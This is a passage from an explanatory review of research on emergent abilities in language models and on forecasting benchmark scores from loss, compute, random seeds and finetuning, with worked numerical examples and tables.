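LaMDA was the only private model whose outputs were available, because BIG-Bench had published them. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which its score jumped under multiple-choice grade and scored them again with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They show four tasks, but Berti and colleagues count only three, because they see no jump on the fourth, a task about Swahili proverbs, even under the original metric.

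*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a more serious objection, which is that the Brier score can improve a lot while a model learns nothing about the questions. Suppose every question has four options and a model always puts all its probability on the first. It is right a quarter of the time. Its Brier score, summed over the options, is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is half the error, even though its predictions contain no more information about the answers.

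Something similar seems to have happened with LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options separately. Both rose at first, even though the probabilities must add up to one. Their explanation is that larger models gave fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the logarithm of a probability near 0 is a large negative number. At a certain model size, the two log-probabilities diverged and scores rose substantially. Some of the smooth early improvement therefore came from the models making less extreme guesses.

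*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a similar pattern in other models. It compares 18 BIG-Bench tasks, six on which performance jumped and twelve on which it rose steadily. On the six, accuracy rose sharply once the models' perplexity on held-out text fell below 8. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point.

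The re-scoring of LaMDA is therefore weaker evidence than that of GPT-3. The Brier score removed the visible jump partly by giving credit for something other than telling right answers from wrong ones. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) still found jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when scoring models by the probability of the correct answer.

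### Making vision models look emergent

In the third test in the 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to choose metrics that would make vision models appear to gain new abilities abruptly. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such abrupt gains in vision models.

Schaeffer et al. (2023) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as network size increased. But when they instead measured the share of test images reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They also tested networks that classify handwritten characters, giving credit only if a network got every image in a set right. Accuracy on single images improved gradually with network size, while accuracy on whole sets stayed low and then rose sharply.

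These experiments show that an all-or-nothing metric is enough to produce a jump like the published ones. They don't show how many of the jumps in language models came about that way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that their claim concerns some of the abilities already reported. They also allow that the scaling laws may contain breaks, in which case some jumps would be real and others would come from the metric.

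The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends trying a continuous metric, looking at easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompts and removing the worked examples from them before anyone calls an ability emergent. Separating the questions matters because a mixture of easy and hard ones can create an apparent threshold that neither group shows by itself.

### All-or-nothing results and metrics chosen afterwards

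In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to the critics that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. While 37 may be closer than −2.591, Wei thinks giving it partial credit would be unhelpful and arbitrary. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy, where the metric that matters may be inherently all-or-nothing. For example, a government worried about AI-written malware mostly needs to know whether the malware will work.

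I think this objection and the 2023 paper are largely compatible.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. They advise anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing metric to use a test large enough to detect small models' rare successes. That is practical for arithmetic, where a program can generate as many problems as needed, but much harder for multiple-choice exams. A tester would need about 30,000 four-option questions to distinguish a model that scores 25.5% from one that scores 25% by guessing.

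Havlík (2025) makes a philosophical version of Wei's point in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. Changing the metric doesn't change whether a model has acquired an ability, and it would be odd for the steepness of a curve to decide whether that ability counts as emergent. Havlík would define emergence by what happens inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as an open question which changes in behavior reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms, so researchers can't yet apply this definition widely. The definition also wouldn't settle whether emergence can be forecast, because a mechanism could form suddenly but at a predictable point.

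A smooth metric helps a forecaster only if someone finds it before the score jumps. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Anyone who measured the height could predict the success. But for many tasks, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning, nobody knows the equivalent of height until a model has solved the task.

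For addition, the equivalent is easy to find because the answer splits into digits. For any task with a reference answer, a forecaster can also measure the loss on the whole answer. This works less well for answers such as mathematical proofs, which can take many forms. A model might become much better at proving a theorem without becoming more likely to write the proof in the answer key.

Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it predicted the all-or-nothing score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one did. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but Wei writes that other behaviors are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. None of the three tests in the 2023 paper involved forecasting a larger model's score from smaller ones. The tests are strong evidence that all-or-nothing scoring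 produced many of the published jumps, but a curve that looks smooth with every model's results included may still have been hard to extrapolate from the smaller models alone.

Wei's best counterexamples are tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. The per-token model can't produce such a curve, because if the chance of a correct token rises steadily, exact match rises too, however long the answer is. On a multiple-choice test, however, a score can fall while the right answer becomes more likely, because the probability of a wrong option may rise even more.

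### From log-probability to a multiple-choice score

All three researchers behind the 2023 paper also worked on a larger study of this problem in 2024. In "Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?", Schaeffer and colleagues examined five families of openly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. One family, Pythia, included eight model sizes with eight saved checkpoints each. Although the title refers to frontier models, the largest model in the study had only 13 billion parameters.

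On ARC Challenge, the correlation with training compute changed as follows over the steps that turn a model's raw probabilities into a score:

| Quantity calculated for each question | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer, among all possible continuations | about 90% |
| Probability of the right answer, among all possible continuations | about 90% |
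| Right answer's share of the listed options' total probability | about 40% |
| Brier score | about 40% |
| Accuracy (multiple-choice grade) | lower still |

These are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. Turning a log-probability into a probability keeps the order, so the second row has to match the first. The big drop comes in the third row, where the wrong options enter the calculation.

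As compute increases, the probabilities of the right and wrong options usually rise together, perhaps because larger models get better at recognizing what kind of phrase could come next. But among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. The right answer's share of the options' total probability guarantees a correct answer only when it is above one half, and for weak models it is often lower.

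The Brier score doesn't restore the link to compute, because it is calculated from the shares in the third row, which retain little information about compute. This is compatible with the 2023 result, in which switching to the Brier score smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, because that result concerned the average over a whole task and the later one concerns single questions. A curve without a visible jump can also be a poor basis for forecasting.

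The pattern extends beyond ARC Challenge. The researchers compared the stages across benchmarks, model families and several ways of summarizing the correlations. The predicted order, from log-probability down to accuracy, held in at least 82% of cases under each of three standard measures of correlation.

The figure for accuracy is low partly because each result can only be zero or one. Even if the smaller models all get a question wrong and the larger ones all get it right, the rank correlation with compute is at most about 0.87. It is below 0.75 if the switch from wrong to right comes within the smallest or largest quarter of the models. This limit does not explain the drop from 90% to 40%, which occurs before any rounding to zero or one.

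It is less certain how much this matters for a benchmark's overall score, because the researchers did not test forecasts of the average.

They suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, to predict when the right option will pull ahead or fall behind. The average probability of wrong options across many questions would not be enough, because it is a poor guide to any single one. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with four options each would need 4,000 curves, including those for the right answers. It is unclear whether such curves can be extrapolated accurately, because the probabilities of the wrong options vary so widely.

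## Training experiments: loss thresholds and differences between random seeds

The re-scoring studies used models that others had already trained, usually one per size, with large gaps between sizes. Researchers who train their own models can fill these gaps by saving each model at many points during training. They can also repeat a run with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices in training such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the text. Both kinds of experiment have found jumps that remain under a continuous metric.

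### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The models had nearly the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese training text, so their losses could be compared.

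On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam of the same type), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The three model sizes followed the same curve of score against loss, so a small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. Plotting scores against compute instead gave different curves for the three sizes on most tasks.

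For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option rose above the level for guessing at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but it did not get better than 0.75, the score for giving every option 25%, until the loss fell below the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect the same is true of LaMDA's smooth Brier curves in the 2023 metric paper. If that paper divided each score by the number of options, as its low values suggest, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks.

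The answer format may explain part of the flat stretch on MMLU. Small models without post-training often can't use lettered options, and *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing them with questions rewritten as text to complete. But GSM8K has no options, and its scores rose above chance at about the same loss. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think difficulty explains the difference, because RACE supplies an article to read, while MMLU requires the model to know the subject already.

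The loss perspective would help a forecaster who knew the threshold. If loss falls with the number of parameters N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

then an ability with a loss threshold of η appears at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here L∞ is the floor on loss, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Because α is small, the predicted model size is very sensitive to the threshold η. With the α of 0.083 measured for Pythia, a 10% error in the distance between the threshold and the floor changes the predicted size by a factor of about three.

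Nobody knows the threshold η until a model has crossed it. Training a small model for a very long time would not find it with less compute, because a model whose size is well matched to its training data reaches any given loss with the least compute. The threshold is therefore most useful for predicting later models trained on the same text. Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses measured on different texts, so their 2.2 can't be compared with MAI-Base-2's 0.80. They also note that instruction tuning can improve MMLU and GSM8K scores, and that there may be no further thresholds for larger models to cross.

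*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports the same pattern in toy models trained to recall sequences of numbers. Larger models acquired the abilities after fewer training examples, but one ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 whatever the model's size, and another at slightly more than 0.1. This supports the idea that loss is a better guide than size to when an ability will appear, but toy models can't show whether a difficult ability such as research mathematics has such a threshold.

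### Hundreds of runs of the same recipe

Du and colleagues trained each of their three main models once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this common practice hides an important cause of jumps: two runs of the same recipe can produce models with different abilities.

Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to count from one number to another and to add long numbers. At each model size, they used 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition. They then tested the models on problems longer than any in training. For addition, the training problems had lengths up to 35, and the test problems had length 40.

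At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one near failure and one near success, with few runs in between. As the models grew, the share of addition runs with an accuracy above 20% mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The most common result, however, jumped from failure to success. Somebody who trains one model per size will usually get a result close to one of the two groups, so their graph can jump even though the chance of success rises gradually.

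For example, suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores zero:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score over many runs | Score of one particular run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Medium | 45% | 41% | 0% |
| Large | 70% | 63% | 90% |

The last column looks like an ability that emerges between the medium and large sizes. This sequence has a probability of 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.70, or 31%, the highest of the eight possible sequences. The jump has a 25% chance of coming one size earlier, and the score has about a 25% chance of falling at some point as the models grow. A forecaster who had only one run of the small model would have an 80% chance of seeing no sign of the ability. Ten runs at that size would have an 89% chance of including at least one success.

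The real curves differed in the same way. On the counting task, one seed's curve jumped sharply and another's was nearly straight. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't make the runs more comparable, because the starting parameters it produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a large one.

Random variation can also produce curves in which scores fall before they rise, which Wei considers the best evidence against the metric explanation. When Zhao and colleagues made their counting models wider, the average score first went down and then up. The successful runs improved throughout, but fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

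To check whether exact match was creating the two peaks, the researchers used a continuous measure of error. For each problem, they took the largest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged these losses over all the problems. An ordinary average over tokens would hide most failures. If a model gives 39 digits a probability of 0.99 and one digit a probability of 0.05, its average loss is only 0.08, but its largest loss is 3.0. The two clusters remained under this measure. The measure is still strict, because one token determines the loss for each problem, but it has no cutoff that could turn a small difference between runs into a large one.

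There was one real threshold in model size, a minimum below which no run was highly successful. On the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to draw on.) On the counting task, models with one layer never managed the longer sequences, however wide they were. Most runs didn't succeed until models were well above the minimum size, so a forecaster who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated this minimum.

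### Reinitialized models on MMLU

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with existing models from the openly available Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the parameters of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives the number as 20 for the larger model's mixtures.

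When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. When they made up 10%, some copies still scored near zero, and the others scored 25% or more. When they made up more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or above. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model already scored that high when the share was 10%.

The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy. They tested this with Hartigan's dip test, which finds the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest single-peaked distribution. If the true distribution had one peak, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). The models' training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so the split was specific to the task.

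Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores near zero is failing to give valid answers. The experiment therefore mainly shows that learning the answer format can depend on the seed, and it is much weaker evidence about whether knowledge or reasoning does. The copies also shared almost all of their original training, so they are a poor guide to how much complete training runs differ. The 1.5-billion-parameter results suggest that this kind of failure soon disappears as models get larger.

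A grammar experiment in the same paper gives a reason to expect some randomness in larger models too. The researchers trained small networks on sentences that fit two rules for turning a statement into a question, then tested which rule each network had learned. Most three-layer networks applied neither rule consistently and scored about 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. The larger networks were more consistent, but the random seed still affected which rule they learned.

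If a developer's next model has a 70% chance of acquiring an ability, even a forecaster who knows this and predicts success has a 30% chance of being wrong. This kind of luck matters less for questions about the best score from any lab. If five labs independently trained similar models, each with a 20% chance of success, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded.

### Single skills and whole benchmarks

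The best evidence from complete training runs comes from Pythia. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters), making ten runs at each size with the originals.

Baherwani and colleagues used ten runs at each of these sizes for *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. In one task, the model read a string and then had to complete a second copy of it. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at each of 160 and 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart.

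To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after a jump and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the later model's performance, which is good evidence that these patterns were what the earlier model lacked. The explanation may not apply to harder abilities, because these tasks require little more than finding the right earlier word.

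Each jump was also measured on a single prompt. Other prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually, as in the item-threshold model.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy at each model size was generally consistent across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked suddenly during training. Every model scored at chance on several of the harder benchmarks, so consistency there means little. On the easier benchmarks, models trained with different seeds reached similar scores but often gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

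The evidence from models with more than a billion parameters mostly fits this pattern:

- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5%.
- *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) gives a standard deviation between runs of 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points at 1.3 billion parameters and less than 0.1 at 3.3 billion. These figures come from three runs each, so the true spread could be several times larger.
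- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy "varies greatly" across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when they all read the text in the same order. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were relatively stable.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained larger models, ten with 7 billion parameters each, from different seeds. These are still far smaller than a model like MAI-Base-2.

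The seed may matter less in large models than experiments on small ones suggest. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models moved closer together again, while those of smaller models never did. The models agreed less on infrequent words than on common ones. Rare skills might therefore vary between seeds for longer, though the study did not measure skills.

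Post-training also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes finetuning one model repeatedly, changing only the seed. On a test of 1,000 questions, the uncertainty from the choice of questions was about ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. A forecaster who accounts only for the size of the test would be overconfident about such a result.

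### Warning signs during training

Some of the randomness may be predictable once a run has started. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny transformers that differed only in their seeds and tried to forecast when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. The warning sign was the formation of an attention head that attends to the previous token, a known component of this ability. The head typically formed about 975 steps before the ability appeared, or roughly 15% of the run. Models that formed the head earlier also tended to gain the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

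Training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it typically gave only 50 steps of warning, when the jump was already under way. Howe then applied the forecasting rule to new runs without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

The rule failed in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The warning sign appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to continue repeated sequences. Combining the warning sign with an early change in the models' behavior removed these false alarms. The 975-step gap also changed by a factor of about 2.3 when Howe altered the learning rate or the batch size, although the warning still tended to come about 84% of the way to the event.

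This is a forecast of individual runs, which most work on emergence doesn't provide. But it requires knowing the ability's components in advance, and nobody has a list of them for writing a long program or proving a theorem. The warning also comes during the training run, which is too late for forecasting next year's models.

### Finetuning as an early test

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast an ability before any model had it. Finetuning, here further training on examples of the task itself, can bring out an ability in models that would otherwise score at chance, so they finetuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On both MMLU and GSM8K, the finetuned models began to score above chance at a higher loss than models without finetuning, meaning earlier in training or at a smaller size. With more finetuning data, this happened at a still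 higher loss.

They describe a model's score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss before finetuning, B is the chance score, A is the slope of the later improvement and E is the loss at which the score leaves chance. They then assume that E depends on the number of finetuning examples, D, through what they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The forecaster fits the constants k, α and C to the finetuned models' scores. To predict when the ability will appear without finetuning, the forecaster then sets D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

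Suppose, using invented numbers, that the score rises above chance at a loss of 2.1 after finetuning on 10,000 examples, 2.0 after 1,000 and 1.9 after 100. Each tenfold cut in data lowers that threshold by 0.1. With α equal to 1, the law gives a threshold of about 1.77 for a prompt with five examples, so a forecaster would expect the ability to appear in ordinary use once a model's loss fell to that level.

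Snell and colleagues fitted the law for MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They used only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, nearly all of which performed at chance without finetuning, to predict the larger models' losses. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, the researchers' standard for success.

That standard of 0.1 is fairly generous. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, a fall in loss of 0.15 corresponds to an increase from 70 to about 325 billion parameters. On the same curve, an error of 0.1 corresponds to somewhat less than a factor of three in model size. The factor would be smaller for the models in the main test, because loss falls faster with size when models are small. Many of the predictions were also much closer than 0.1.

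The method was rerun without the most advanced checkpoints to see how early it worked. It could still predict the point of emergence from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one prediction between two successful ones narrowly missed the standard for success, so exactly how early the method works there is uncertain.

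A fourfold lead in compute is short, because doubling both a model's parameters and its training text uses roughly four times the compute. PaLM, the first model to beat chance on Word in Context, used about five times as much compute as the earlier models, so the method might have given no usable warning from those models even if it worked as well on that test as it did on MMLU. A lab that increases compute tenfold between models would pass the whole forecasting window with a single new model. The forecaster would also need time to finetune many checkpoints, which few people outside a lab can access.

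The law predicts the point at which a score rises above chance, and was not designed to predict how high the score will go. Models have already passed that point on benchmarks like Humanity's Last Exam. The law could be more useful for an ability that current models lack entirely, such as a dangerous one that a government wants to detect early.

Even the largest of the three LLaMA 2 models solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, on the first attempt. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to do better than chance at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no such model existed.

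Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the approach correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA would start to score above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. The two versions were trained on different text, but their losses were measured on the same held-out text. All the models in these experiments were similar transformers, however, and Snell and colleagues say the predictions may not transfer to other architectures or to models trained on another model's outputs.

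Finetuning also requires many examples with known answers, which are available by the thousand for school mathematics but not for an unsolved conjecture. Snell and colleagues say finetuning may be less effective for AI agents, which may have to combine many different skills, and call for more tests of the method's limits. They contrast their fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on tasks where the smaller models had already begun to improve.

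## Predicting large models' scores from small ones

OpenAI got its thousandfold lead from a simple method. A team trains a series of small models by one recipe, fits a curve to their results, and extends the curve to a large model it can afford to train only once. The team controls the training text, the model's design and the test, so conditions for forecasting a score are about as good as they can be. Later studies still disagree about how often the method works.

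### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. In the first, made shortly after the training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of code. It did this by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The second concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the problem's tests. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

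average of −log(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and a and k are positive constants. Averaging the logarithms gives hard problems more weight than averaging the pass rates would. If a model's pass rate is 90% on one problem and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to 30%. A single problem with a pass rate of zero would make the left side infinite. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very close. The other forecasts were almost as good, by OpenAI's account, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

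OpenAI recorded these predictions before training finished, so they are better evidence than most later results, for which researchers tested predictions against held-back scores from models they had already trained.

The technical report also includes a task on which extrapolation would have been badly wrong. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

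### Averages and single tasks

A year later, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to predict an average over many tasks. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three large collections of text. They first fitted a scaling law for loss, which took account of both compute and the number of training tokens per parameter. Then they related the loss L to the average share of questions that a model got wrong:

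error(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit. At a very high loss, the second term vanishes, so the error is ε. As the loss falls, the second term grows and the error drops.

Their main test was a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, which took about 20 times as much compute as all the runs used for the fit. The table gives the size of each miss as a percentage of the model's actual error rate:

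| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 3% |

For a model that gets 30% of questions wrong, a miss of 80% would mean forecasting an error rate of 54% or 6%. The average across tasks was much easier to predict, because tasks that turn out better than expected offset tasks that turn out worse.

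The 0.05% error was partly luck, however. When Gadre and colleagues fitted the trend without the largest of the six models, the error on the same average rose to 10.6%. Their forecast for another model, with fewer parameters and more training text, was off by 3.6%. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which a model of about 150 million parameters already beat chance by ten points. They left predicting single tasks to future work, although most forecasting questions are about a single benchmark.

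### Tasks without a simple trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks and plotted each score against the models' loss. On 18 of them, or 39%, the score followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss with an exponential function. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where scores fell as the loss improved
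- nonmonotonic, where scores changed direction
- noisy, where scores rose but scattered widely
- trendless, where scores had no clear relation to loss
- breakthrough, where scores stayed flat and then climbed along an S-shaped curve

The paper sets no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another reader might have counted a few more or a few fewer tasks as predictable. Even so, a large share of ordinary tasks clearly did not follow the simple trend.

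Lourie and colleagues also found that conclusions about training data could depend on the text used to measure loss. They compared models trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups' HellaSwag scores followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to score much higher at any given loss. RedPajama contains code and C4 has very little, so training on RedPajama lowers the loss on code without necessarily improving common sense. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training text looked better.

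The test format also mattered. The researchers compared ten tasks found in both the 2024 data and DataDecide, another team's public collection of training runs. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the 2024 data but rose cleanly in DataDecide. The two teams had used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, the DataDecide models showed no visible trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. The researchers had to drop another shared task, SIQA, because the older testing software had a wrong answer key.

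### A formula for single benchmarks

A team at Apple reached a much more hopeful conclusion later in 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the models on twelve popular benchmarks. They skipped loss altogether and fitted accuracy, Q, directly to training compute, C:

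−log(Q) = A / C^α

A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. The formula can be written as Q = exp(−A / C^α), which has the same form as exact match in the per-token model, with compute in place of model size. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since a benchmark mixes questions of many kinds. The Apple team chose the formula because it fitted the scores, but doesn't explain why it should hold. A plain power law for accuracy would always flatten as compute rises, whereas the scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag first steepened and then flattened.

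On a multiple-choice test, a model that guesses has a score above zero, so the researchers rescaled these scores first:

Q′ = (Q − chance) / (1 − chance)

If guessing earns 25%, a score of 40% becomes 20% when scores are rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. The analysis also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too erratic to help.

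The curves were fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and then used to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about two percentage points. It was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, at 5.6. On LBPP, a set of programming problems, the error was 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score because even the large models did poorly. A formula with six constants instead of two fitted the small runs better but predicted the large ones slightly worse, with an average error of 2.5 points.

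For example, if one model scores 30% at 10²¹ FLOPs and another scores 50% at 10²², −log(Q) falls from 1.204 to 0.693. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies −log(Q) by 0.576, which makes α about 0.24. Another tenfold increase would bring −log(Q) to 0.399, for a score of 67%, and the next would bring it to 0.230, for a score of 79%.

The forecast depends heavily on the two starting scores. If the second model had scored 53% by chance, the forecast for 10²³ would have been 72% instead of 67%.

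It also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If wrong answer keys limit the benchmark to 90%, the formula needs another constant, E:

−log(Q) = A / C^α + E

With a ceiling of 90%, E is 0.105. The table compares the forecast using this ceiling with the original forecast, and with one for a developer who uses a better recipe from 10²³ FLOPs onward. The better recipe is assumed to have the same effect as tripling the compute.

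| Training compute (FLOPs) | Original forecast | 90% ceiling | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (observed) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10²² (observed) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 67% | 66% | 74% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% | 76% | 84% |
| 10²⁵ | 88% | 82% | 90% |

The ceiling barely changes the forecast for the next model but changes the forecast two models later considerably. Scores well below a ceiling therefore provide little information about where it is. When the Apple team estimated ceilings from their data, the results were plausible for PIQA, a test of physical common sense (90%), and for HellaSwag (91%), where the forecast error fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. For WebQS, a set of factual questions, the estimated ceiling was 51%, which the team thinks is unlikely to be right. The WebQS forecast error still fell from 1.7 points to 0.3, so a curve can give a good short-range forecast even if it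 would be badly wrong further out.

Changing the training recipe can also keep scores on some benchmarks from rising at all, rather than just shifting the curve. Krajewski and colleagues ran their main experiments on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. When they trained a second series on C4 alone, scores on eight general tasks still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A forecaster could not have predicted this from the first series' GSM8K curve.

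The basic formula is based on runs that all used 20 training tokens per parameter. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens predicted held-out runs to within 1.8 points on average, including runs with 160 tokens per parameter. The team did not test the formula on models after instruction tuning or other post-training.

### One step or two

The usual alternative to a direct formula has two stages. The forecaster first predicts a loss from compute, often the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, and then predicts the score from that loss. Meta used this approach for its Llama 3 models, and Gadre and colleagues used a version of it.

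The Apple team tried both approaches on the same runs. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average in this comparison, and the two-stage methods missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points, depending on whether a straight line or an S-shaped curve connected loss to score. (The paper's other comparison, with the six-constant formula, puts the direct formula's average miss at 2.0 points, which is still less than half as much.)

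Errors compound because the second stage starts from the first stage's mistake. Suppose that the score follows

score = 1 / (1 + exp(10 × (L − L₀)))

where L₀ is the loss at which the model scores 50%. Near that point, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss moves the score by five percentage points. The second curve also has errors of its own, particularly at losses lower than any the small models reached. The two mistakes can cancel, but a forecaster can't count on that.

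*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the second stage causes errors even without any from the first. Even when given the model's true loss at the point being predicted, S-shaped curves missed the scores by 3.6 points on average over 66 tasks. Their errors were about four times as large on new model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

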